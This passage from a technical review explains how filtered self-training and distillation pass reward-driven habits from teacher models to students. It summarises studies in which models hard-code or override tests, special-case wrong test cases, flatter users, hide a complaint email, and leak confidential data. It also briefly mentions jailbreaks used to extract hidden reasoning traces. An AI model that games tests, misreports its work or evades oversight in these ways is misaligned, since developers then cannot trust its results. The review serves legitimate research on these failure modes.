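Keeping the best of n answers compounds faster still. If the model learns the distribution of selected answers exactly in each round, k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single round of best-of-nᵏ. For example, if answers that game the scoring always score highest and start at 2% of the model's output, their share rises to about 10%, 40% and 92% after one, two and three rounds of best-of-5.

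With a pass/fail reward, r is 0 or 1, so rᵏ equals r and exact fitting changes nothing after the first round. The model then gives 80% sound and 20% gaming answers, and further selection can't change that mix because all of them pass. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for a closely related loop, showing that the model stops changing only when all the outputs it still produces earn the same reward.

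In practice, models trained in pass/fail loops keep improving after the first round, because networks fit their data imperfectly and newly solved questions add new examples. But most of the gain comes in the first round. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, the small Gemma model gained 10.6 points in the first round and another 5.1 over the next three. The share of problems it solved at least once in 20 attempts rose from 76.0% to 83.0% in the first round and barely changed afterward.

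Because fitting is imperfect, the 80/20 split can also shift. If hard-coded outputs are easier to learn than sound code, their share will gradually rise from round to round, and a pass/fail reward won't counteract this. Restarting from the base model, as STaR and ReST-EM do, only partly helps, because the training data still come from the latest model.

### Current loops

*Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes ReST as commonly used in post-training. Its own version guards against lucky guesses by first identifying sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably earn good rewards, then picking the best transcript that follows such a sequence.

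Developers also vary the filter. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists filters based on correct final answers, adherence to written principles, majority votes among samples, and the model's own judgement. It warns that biases may grow when one model both writes and judges. The formula above shows why, since if a judge scores its own style slightly higher than the alternatives, that advantage compounds with every round.

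Other systems alternate filtered imitation with policy-gradient training, as DeepSeek did once in building R1. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this repeatedly in *EvolveSearch* to train a web-search agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each iteration they ran group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on 8,000 new questions and kept the transcripts with a reward of at least 0.7. They then fine-tuned the original model on a selection of these transcripts and started the next GRPO run from the fine-tuned model.

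After three iterations, the agent averaged 76.2% on question sets like those in training, compared with 73.8% for reinforcement learning alone on the same data. On unfamiliar question sets, the difference was only half a point. Zhang and colleagues chose among the high-reward transcripts by how many times the agent had called its search tool. This criterion acts as a second reward outside the reward function, so repeated selection should favour agents that search more, whether or not the extra searches help.

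*ReST-RL* (2025) combines the two methods more closely. It uses reward to choose promising partial solutions, has the model write new continuations of them, and trains on those continuations with GRPO instead of imitating them.

### Three rounds of imitation against GRPO

Iteration should bring rejection sampling closer to reinforcement learning, since each round draws fresh samples. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) measured how much closer three rounds bring it.

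The task was a generated number puzzle with a single integer answer. One puzzle is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median, which is 652. Every run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with four billion parameters, using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and freezes the rest. Rejection sampling and GRPO used the same questions and pass/fail verifier. Rejection sampling drew 192 answers per question from the base model and trained on the correct ones. GRPO drew eight answers at a time from the current model over 300 steps and trained on both correct and incorrect ones.

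Chaudhry registered hypotheses before training and ran each arm with three random seeds. He tuned rejection sampling over 27 runs but used a single GRPO recipe, taken largely from earlier work. The central comparison used 73 questions that the base model had answered correctly between one and seven times out of eight, the kind GRPO can learn from.

On 300 new puzzles, GRPO scored 77.8% and rejection sampling 66.9%, a gap of 10.9 points. GRPO had drawn more samples in this comparison, but it still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other question sets where both methods drew the same number. The base model scored 67.3% before either kind of training, so one round of rejection sampling had not improved accuracy when measured by taking the model's most probable token at every step.

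Three rounds of rejection sampling, each drawing from the latest model, raised the score to 70.1%. That recovers 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. Chaudhry treats the figure as suggestive because re-evaluating a model on a different machine could move its score by up to 2.3 points.

The experiment doesn't separate the causes of the remaining gap. GRPO also learned from failures, refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, and used a higher learning rate. The weighting of questions probably matters too. In the mixed-difficulty set, hard questions supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that rejection sampling kept, and GRPO made most of its gains on hard puzzles. Chaudhry suggests that capping the number of answers per question might narrow the gap.

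Xiong and colleagues had found filtered imitation competitive with GRPO, but they drew new samples at every iteration from a pool of about 860,000 problems. The two results are compatible if resampling more often brings a loop closer to reinforcement learning.

Chaudhry also looked at whether training made the model more reliable or widened the range of puzzles it could solve. GRPO raised the accuracy of a single random sample from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. The iterated loop raised it to 58.5%, but much of that gain may come from formatting, since a control run that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. With 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, the base model already solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%, so GRPO made the model more reliable without widening the range of puzzles it could solve.

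The formula for repeated selection implies something similar, because an answer with zero probability under π₀ keeps zero probability however large k becomes. But the base model left only two of the 100 puzzles unsolved, so this test could hardly have detected wider coverage. The comparison also used only one family of synthetic puzzles and one base model. Chaudhry drew no conclusion from a set of longer puzzles, where 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers hit the length limit.

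### Reward hacking that spreads to new tasks

A puzzle with one integer answer is hard to game. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) ran expert iteration with deliberately faulty rewards. They built eight sets of short tasks in which the best-scoring response was dishonest, unhelpful or harmful.

The four training sets rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's opinion, endorsing a user's factual mistake, telling people what they already believed about events they had not seen, or picking whichever answer the grader had labelled with the most points. The four test sets involved more serious misconduct. In one, the model could choose code that hard-coded the expected test results. In another, it played an email assistant and could hide a message complaining about the assistant's behaviour.

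The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers first trained to reason in a scratchpad that the reward ignored. In each of 15 rounds, the model answered 100 prompts from every training set five times each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The only reward hacks it saw during these rounds were its own. By the end, it hacked the reward on the test sets an average of 2.6 times as often as before. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on the email assistant test set to 19 points on the code selection test set.

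After training, the scratchpads also more often contained reasoning about what the user believed and how the answer would be evaluated. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the rounds reinforced whatever reasoning led to selected answers across all four training sets, and that this reasoning carried over to new tasks. The compounding formula doesn't cover this carryover, because it describes how selection shifts the answers to a given question. The test questions had no part in the selection, and the model's answers to them changed only because the same weights produce all its answers.

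It is unclear how far the result applies to real training. Every prompt in the loop was hackable, which is true of only a small part of most training data, and the hacks were easy to find. The 2.6-fold increase is also measured against the model before the loop, so part of it may not come from the faulty rewards. In separate fine-tuning runs, training on honest and harmless answers also raised the rate of hacking in most settings, perhaps because almost any fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards.

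### When users do the selecting

Users can do the selecting without a developer. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and users typically enlarge the one they like. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects these enlarged pictures, so anyone who trains a model on it is training on the users' choices.

Ferbach and colleagues modelled this as a loop. The current model produces K candidates, a user picks one with probability proportional to eʳ, where r measures how much the user likes it, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by eʳ and rescales. After t rounds the result is the optimum of RLHF with reward r and a KL coefficient of 1/t, which is the earlier formula with eʳ in place of r. Over many rounds the models come to maximise r, even though each one learns only to predict recorded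 examples and nobody computes a reward.

The process is slower when K is small, because one round with K candidates can multiply an output's frequency by at most K. The average of eʳ still rises every round, by an amount that depends on how much the outputs differ in appeal, and in the long run the model produces only the most-liked kind of output.

Ferbach and colleagues tried the loop on an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When they selected pictures that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the model collapsed towards aeroplanes within ten rounds. The classes also became steadily more unequal when the researchers selected pictures the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the class, because its confidence varied between classes.

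Mixing in original data limits how much the model changes, much as a KL penalty does. With two original pictures for every selected one, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the model can move only a limited distance from the reference data if selected output makes up less than 1/K of the mix, where K is the number of options in each choice (so less than a quarter for a choice among four). However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data failed to protect a model against users who chose maliciously.

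These results assume that users know what they like and that their tastes don't change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let tastes drift towards whatever the model currently produces. If training uses only selected output, a kind of output that starts with a large enough lead in both the model and users' tastes takes over completely, and users end up preferring it. The loop's end point then depends on its starting point, and there are as many possible end points as kinds of output. With enough reference data in every round, the loop reaches the same end point from any start.

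Both theories describe one model that is retrained on its own selected output and fits that output exactly. The web mixes the output of many models with human writing, and people post text for many reasons besides liking it, so selection there is weaker and favors different qualities at once.

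## Distillation and synthetic reasoning traces

In distillation, a student model imitates another model, the teacher, rather than its own selected answers as in self-training. The teacher has often been trained with reinforcement learning, and how much the teacher's reward influences the student depends on the training signal. A developer can train the student on text the teacher wrote, on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, or on the teacher's scores for text the student wrote.

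### Three ways to imitate a reinforced teacher

Fine-tuning on the teacher's text is what most people now mean by distillation. The teacher writes an answer to a prompt, and training adjusts the student, π, to minimise

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | hₜ)

where yₜ is the token at position t and hₜ is everything before it, meaning the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. This is the SFT loss with a machine in place of the human writer. Lambert shows that its average equals the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot affect, plus KL(π_T ‖ π), where π_T is the teacher. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough student, the minimum is an exact copy of the teacher, including everything reinforcement did to it. In practice there are only a few answers per prompt. The reward shows only in what the teacher writes and how often, so a habit that the reward made common gets through easily, while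 a rare one may never appear in the data.

Because this method needs only text, developers can use it on a competitor's model through its public interface. According to Lambert, closed providers have stopped returning reasoning traces, and developers have turned to open models, which expose the full trace, or to jailbreaks that recover the hidden traces.

Matching full token probabilities gives the student more to learn from at each position:

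loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ π_T(v | hₜ) · log π(v | hₜ)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the text can come from the teacher or from an existing corpus. Suppose the teacher has written "17 + 25 =" and gives 42 a probability of 0.90 and 32 a probability of 0.03. A sampled answer would most likely contain only the 42, while the full probabilities also show that the teacher sometimes fails to carry the ten. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and normally a shared tokenizer, so it works best within one company's family of models. A short list of the most likely tokens conveys most of the information. Yu, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Distillation*, found that the top seven tokens held over 90% of the probability on average across 20 sequences from a small Qwen model.

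Full probabilities can even reveal the reward. The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is π_T ∝ π₀ · exp(R/β), where π₀ is the model the teacher started from. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(x, y) = β · [log π_T(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

If reinforcement raised one answer from 1% to 8% and another from 1% to 2%, the first answer's reward was higher by β · ln 4. Anyone with the models from before and after reinforcement could therefore rank two answers by reward without seeing the reward function. Real teachers stop short of the optimum, so the calculation gives a reward for which the teacher would be optimal, which may not be the one its developers wrote. Of the two models, only the teacher, π_T, appears in the student's loss, and its probabilities combine this reward with everything the teacher had learned before reinforcement.

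In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, and at each position the loss compares the two models' probabilities:

loss = Σₜ KL(π(· | hₜ) ‖ π_T(· | hₜ))

A student trained only on the teacher's text never practises continuing from its own mistakes. In the classical analysis of imitation learning, such a student's expected error can grow with the square of the answer's length, but only in proportion to the length if an expert corrects the student's own attempts. Lambert treats the application to language models as an analogy, because the analysis is based on counting right and wrong actions and a language model's loss is not.

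On-policy distillation also reverses the direction of the KL divergence, which matters when the student cannot copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher is the earlier coding model, which writes 80% sound solutions and 20% that game the tests. The text-distillation loss is infinite for a student that never games the tests, because the student assigns zero probability to some of the teacher's answers. The on-policy loss for the same student is only ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, compared with 1.61 for a student that always games the tests. On-policy distillation thus lets a limited student drop a minority behaviour of the teacher with only a small penalty. A student able to match the teacher exactly would end at 80/20 under either loss.

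### The teacher's log-probability as a reward

Expanding the on-policy loss at a single position gives

KL(π ‖ π_T) = Σᵥ π(v) · log π(v) − Σᵥ π(v) · log π_T(v)

The first term is the student's entropy with a minus sign, and the second sum is the average of log π_T over tokens the student would write. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average of log π_T plus an entropy bonus. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, read this as reinforcement learning in which the teacher's log-probability is the reward for each token. The policy-gradient update uses the advantage

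Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ | hₜ) − log π(yₜ | hₜ)

If the student writes 42, which it gave a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.9, the advantage is ln(0.9/0.2), or +1.50. If it writes 32, which it gave a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.03, the advantage is ln(0.03/0.3), or −2.30. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes this sampled-token version as the most widely adopted, because comparing the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of computation.

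The reward at each token in on-policy distillation depends only on the prediction at that point, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) points out, whereas a verifier's reward depends on whether the answer is correct. A sensible-looking step therefore scores well even in a solution that fails. On-policy distillation samples and updates as reinforcement learning does, but its signal, like that of next-token prediction, does not account for later outcomes.

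Cui and colleagues tested how far the comparison with reinforcement holds. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and their two teachers were copies of that model after further reinforcement learning. With one teacher, the student's accuracy on three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But the trained students solved no problem that the original model could not also solve given enough attempts. After extra sampling and a manual check, the original had solved 73 problems at least once. The two trained students solved 65 and 63 of these, most of them more reliably than the original did. More sampling might still change these counts, and the models were small.

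A third pairing, with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as the teacher and a smaller base model as the student, failed in a way familiar from reinforcement learning. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. The loss fell smoothly throughout training. Even before training, the teacher's scores favoured the student's few overlong, repetitive answers, probably because both models can easily predict repeated text. The advantage is negative on average, so text on which the models agree scores relatively well.

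Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, with the teacher as the reward model. Excluding answers that hit the limit from the loss raised average accuracy on four competition sets from 10.2% to 13.2%. Fine-tuning the student on worked examples beforehand prevented the collapse. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text could hardly have caused this failure, because that text contains almost no answers that hit the limit. On-policy distillation therefore belongs with reinforcement learning when judging risk, even though its goal is to match another model.

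### How developers make reasoning traces

Reasoning traces for text distillation usually start as samples from a teacher model trained with reinforcement learning. Developers then filter and edit the traces, and every edit selects for something other than the teacher's original reward.

For R1's first fine-tuning set, DeepSeek had R1-Zero write several solutions to each of a few thousand prompts. DeepSeek kept solutions with a correct answer and a readable format, and discarded repetitive or mixed-language text. The answer check accepts any solution that ends correctly, even by a lucky guess, while the format rules favor traces that people can follow, at least on the surface.

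DeepSeek also had annotators rewrite some of the traces in a conversational style. A language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* says the main motive was to improve the product, and acknowledges that the style may earn the model unwarranted trust. This matters to the safety case for predictors because a trace can get its humanlike voice from editing even though its strategy came from reward.

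Another edit is to cut dead ends. Imagine a trace that adds 17 and 25, forgets to carry and gets 32, notices that 17 + 20 is already 37, and starts again to get 42. A condensed version goes straight to 42. This trains the student to make the right choice immediately, where the teacher made it only after trying the wrong one. It also removes the example of catching a mistake, so a student trained only on such traces has no examples of how to recover when it makes one.

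Some methods, such as STaR's rationalisation, generate reasoning with a hint and delete the hint before training. This selects for text that fits information the student will not have. Lambert describes a newer version that Cursor used to train its coding model, Composer 2.5. A judge reviews attempts from reinforcement learning for common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. The model being trained then acts as its own teacher, with the hint in its context, and training pushes the model without the hint towards the hinted continuation. If the hint is a general lesson, such as checking that a file exists, the model may learn to apply it unprompted. But the model learns to sound sure of things it cannot know when the hint gives away a fact that isn't in the prompt.

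### DeepSeek-R1, checkpoint by checkpoint

DeepSeek called the intermediate versions of R1 Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Sorted by training loss alone, the category changes at almost every step:

| Checkpoint | Latest training step | Category by loss |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining on web pages and e-books | Predictor |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement of V3-Base | Reinforced policy |
| Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand edited R1-Zero traces | Predictor |
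| Dev2 | Reinforcement of Dev1 | Reinforced policy |
| Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 samples, mostly from Dev2 | Depends on the starting weights |
| R1 | Reinforcement of Dev3 | Reinforced policy |
| R1-Distill students | SFT of smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples | Predictor |

R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers, in 10,400 steps of 512 each. Dev1 was fine-tuned on a few thousand traces, without any reward in its own training, and achieved about 70% of R1-Zero's gain on the 2024 mathematics examination. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shortfall to the small fine-tuning set. On an instruction-following test, Dev1 scored 71.7% and R1-Zero scored 46.6%.

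For Dev2, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language, which made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced accuracy. The reward therefore partly shaped the wording of Dev2's reasoning, and Dev2 then generated the 600,000 reasoning samples for the next round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3 compared answers with the reference when fixed rules could not check them. The full set for that round contained roughly 4.3 billion tokens.

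Dev3 is hard to classify because its category depends on the starting checkpoint. Fine-tuning V3-Base on these 800,000 samples produces a predictor under the loss-based definition, while continuing from Dev2 on the same samples produces a reinforced policy. The two models might be hard to tell apart on tasks that the samples cover well.

The last round of reinforcement mostly made the answers more appealing to people, or to models standing in for people. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and the score on Arena-Hard, a similar test, rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. DeepSeek had trained its helpfulness reward model on DeepSeek-V3's judgments, collected in Arena-Hard's prompt format, so some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from the reward's similarity to the test.

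DeepSeek did not put the students through that last step or use reward to train them in any other way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the students outperformed the small models that DeepSeek tried to train directly by reinforcement. A developer with a strong teacher trained by reinforcement therefore has a practical reason to produce students that are predictors by the loss definition, relying on the reward used to train the teacher.

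### Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 and the clean restart

A pipeline from July 2026 makes the choice of starting weights explicit. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a Tencent model for robots that takes in images and text and produces answers such as grasping points, routes and plans. Tencent trained it in this order:

1. Pretraining on images and text with the next-token loss produced a predictor.
2. Fine-tuning on a broad mixture, with a few tens of thousands of checked reasoning traces, produced another predictor. Its navigation examples came from a program that computes shortest paths, so this model was partly imitating a planner.
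3. Reinforcement learning produced a reinforced policy. The reward depended on the task. For pointing, it fell steadily with the distance from the target.
4. The reinforced policy wrote four traces for each question in a large pool, and about a million traces survived filtering.
5. Tencent went back to the pretrained checkpoint from step 1 and fine-tuned it on these traces together with ordinary question-and-answer data. By its loss, the result is a predictor.
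6. Tencent reinforced two copies of that model, one on graded rewards and one on mostly pass/fail rewards, and merged their weights. The released model is a reinforced policy.

Step 4 used three filters. The first required an answer to reach a threshold on the reward from step 3, which had already been used to train the model that wrote the traces. In the second, a language model rejected traces that were incoherent, repetitive or took shortcuts. The third favoured questions on which the remaining traces agreed. This screens out lucky guesses, but it also favours questions the model already answers reliably over the hardest ones.

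Tencent restarted because continuing from the reinforced model would have carried over its narrow range of outputs. The restart removes any change that reinforcement made to the weights, unless its effects show up in the million traces. A tendency that appears only on unusual prompts, outside the question pool, would probably not survive. Habits of reasoning that appear throughout the traces would survive, because the new model learns to reproduce them. Nearly all of the step 5 model's long reasoning came from a reinforced policy.

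### Installing mechanisms or learning when to use them

Whether a distilled student has changed more or less than a reinforced model is partly a question about their internals. Byrnes, in arguing that imitation supplies most of what language models can do, cites an interpretability finding that reinforcement mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The finding comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They tried to rebuild a reasoning model out of its own base model:

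1. They recorded the reasoning model's internal activations for each sentence of its traces. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations with a few features, sorted the sentences into between 5 and 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. They fed the same traces to the base model and found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. For each category they trained a steering vector, a fixed direction to add to the base model's activations, that pushed its prediction towards the reasoning model's.
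3. They let the base model solve new problems. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, its activations determined the category, and the matching vector steered the base model.

The experiment measured what share of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model this hybrid closed. If a few interventions at the right moments close most of the gap, the base model already had the abilities and only failed to use them at the right times.

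For four models trained by reinforcement alone, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap on average over three sets of mathematics problems, while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models distilled from R1, but that figure matches their detailed results only if it includes QwQ-32B, which was fine-tuned and then trained by reinforcement. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. For two of the reinforced models, choosing categories at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the timing and type of steering mattered.

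Averages over these models can mislead, because the gaps differ in size. Distillation took Llama-3.1-8B from 32.3% to 94.0% on one test set, while the smallest reinforced model gained only nine points. The fairest comparison is between two models that both started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with similar scores. On the same test set, the hybrid closed 60% of the gap for the reinforced model and 15% for the distilled one, which is still a clear difference but a smaller one than the averages suggest.

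Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could mean their steering vectors were too crude to capture what distillation did. Their categories also lean towards mathematics. The hybrid uses the reasoning model at every step to determine where to intervene, which is help that a base model alone would not have. All four reinforced models came from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all four distilled models had R1 as their teacher, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the training method from that of the particular teacher. None of the models has more than 32 billion parameters.

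Other evidence supports this. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports circuit analyses in which fine-tuning and distillation led models to use many new attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), while GRPO led them to use far fewer. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found little difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement when a model had adapted only slightly to a new task. Under stronger pressure to adapt, fine-tuning overwrote parts of the base model's circuits, while reinforcement largely preserved them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives theoretically that reinforcement strengthens every valid strategy the model already has, whereas fine-tuning leaves only the strategies in the demonstrations. Forgetting also depends heavily on how well the student matches the teacher. Traces from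 Qwen3-32B caused far more forgetting in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base.

Both halves of the claim are disputed. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on traces seemed to change a model's behaviour more than it added new reasoning ability. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* mentions work in which models trained with reinforcement learning found solutions absent from the base model.

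If the finding holds, it undermines the assumption that imitation changes a model less than reinforcement does. A base model fine-tuned on a reinforced teacher's traces would still be a predictor by its loss, but its internals could have changed more than those of a model trained directly with reinforcement. However, the new mechanisms may not come from the reward. R1 was trained from V3-Base, which is far larger than any of R1's students. If reinforcement mostly taught R1 when to use abilities V3-Base already had, then the mechanisms the students acquired came largely from V3-Base's pretraining, and the reward shaped when they use them.

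## What a student inherits: the experiments

A student that learns to reason from a reinforced teacher might also pick up the teacher's bad habits. Researchers test for this by training a student on the output of a teacher with a known fault, then looking for the fault in the student. In some experiments the fault is visible in the training text. In others, researchers filtered it out or had the teacher produce something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. Most of these teachers got their fault from a system prompt or fine-tuning, and very few from reinforcement, so some results apply to reinforced teachers better than others.

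### Visible hacks: Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle that they could solve or cheat on. The puzzle is to combine some numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). The model receives two Python files and can edit both. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other contains the test. A hack is an answer that passes the test without solving the original puzzle.

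The teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote about 16,000 answers. When it could not find a solution, it sometimes hacked the test without being asked to, for example by making the test always return True. Khalifa and colleagues then applied the usual filter, keeping every answer that passed the test. That left 15,599 answers, of which about 1.2%, fewer than 200, were hacks.

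They fine-tuned open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on this set for five epochs. Right after fine-tuning, the students hacked at a rate near zero. They then trained the students with reinforcement learning on 4,000 new puzzles, with a reward for passing the test and a small one for format. Within 100 steps, several models had begun to hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had the highest hacking rates, both ending above 96%.

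Two controls link this outcome to the demonstrations. When Khalifa and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and applied the same reinforcement learning to eight instruction-tuned models, only two learned to hack, and neither was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B. When they deleted the hacks from the fine-tuning set and changed nothing else, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked during reinforcement learning and eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

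The demonstrations may also have taught a particular method. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by overriding the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

Repeated selection should produce this growth from 1.2% to a large majority, because a hack always passes while an honest attempt sometimes fails. If honest attempts pass 70% of the time and the model cannot tell in advance which puzzles it will solve, each round of selection multiplies the ratio of hacks to honest attempts by 1/0.7. Starting from 1.2%, hacks become the majority in the thirteenth round.

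Not every student was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. To test whether small models had seen too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 answers with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% hacking with all three sets, and got there sooner when the share of hacks was higher. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at roughly 45% to 52% with the others. Oddly, these rates were all lower than the roughly 60% that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached with reinforcement alone. Perhaps the fine-tuning also taught the model to solve more puzzles honestly, leaving it less to gain from cheating.

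The habit spread to ordinary programming problems, where the models hard-coded the results of the visible tests. Of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% were such hacks in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38% were after both fine-tuning and reinforcement. In Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement. A language model labelled the solutions, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

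A developer who tested Qwen3-8B on the puzzles right after fine-tuning would have found it well behaved. Leaving aside its earlier training, the model also counted as a predictor by the loss definition at that point. But the hacks in its data had already changed how it would respond to a flawed reward later. Khalifa and colleagues studied one kind of cheating, which takes a single step and is not concealed, so slower or better-hidden hacks might pass from teacher to student differently.

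### Data with the misbehaviour removed

Deleting the hacks was enough in Countdown-Code, where an exact check could find every one, but not in a small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, where researchers kept the reasoning that led up to the answers.

The model received coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong, so it could pass them all only by writing a special case for the wrong one. Under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, it did so 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with a language model and by hand. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 answers without the system prompt.

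On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model special-cased more often than the original had. When the researchers instead kept the system prompt during fine-tuning, special-casing became less common. Of the reasoning traces that came with the honest answers, half mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one trace, the model considered a workaround for the incorrect expected results, then decided to write the correct logic first and did so.

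The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on honest answers from GPT-4o-mini. Special-casing rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both done it often before training. In every model, training without the system prompt left more special-casing than training with it. Because the effect also appeared in other models, the open discussion of tests probably accounts for at least part of it. The researchers did not report a run on the code alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was necessary. They confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they do not think it explains why frontier models hack today.

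The teacher in this experiment was the same model as the student, given an extra instruction. A teacher that had learned from reward to produce reasoning about its grader could generate similar traces, and a filter that checks only final answers would not remove them. The experiment makes this risk plausible but does not measure it.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) used training data that contained only tool calls and their results, with no reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to include adversarial behaviour, wrote about 1,000 such sequences. In one, an agent assigned to analyse student submissions also lowers the priority of another service's process. Gemini then deleted the harmful steps to make a filtered set. For comparison, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote sequences that were harmless from the start.

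The student was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Dixit placed each version of it in a simulated workplace where an agent can leak confidential information, and ran the scenario 1,000 times:

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 4.6% |
| Sequences with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same sequences with those steps deleted | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
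| Harmless from the start, written by Claude | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

Deleting the harmful steps made no measurable difference. Dixit concludes that the adversarial prompt had affected the whole of each sequence, an effect known as phantom transfer. The effect could be transmitted through word choice or the order of the tool calls, but the experiment does not show which. Gemini and Llama come from different companies, so this kind of transfer does not require the teacher and student to share an origin.

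The comparison sets suggest a smaller effect. The filtered data raised leaking by 20 points, but Gemini's harmless sequences raised it by almost 11, leaving about nine points that the adversarial prompt could explain. Harmful steps that the filter missed, or gaps where it deleted something, could also explain some of those nine. The leak scenario used only one prompt, and every model scored zero on separate tests for scheming. Dixit designed the sequences to resemble the output of an agent trained with reinforcement learning, but the adversarial tendency came from an instruction.

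### Traits with no visible sign in the data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt to love cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and filter out any answer that contains anything else. A student fine-tuned on these lists, without the system prompt, then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), both prompted and fine-tuned teachers can pass on traits, and the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

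A short calculation shows why a common origin would help. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the number prompts with respect to its weights. The outputs of the two models then differ by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

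Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

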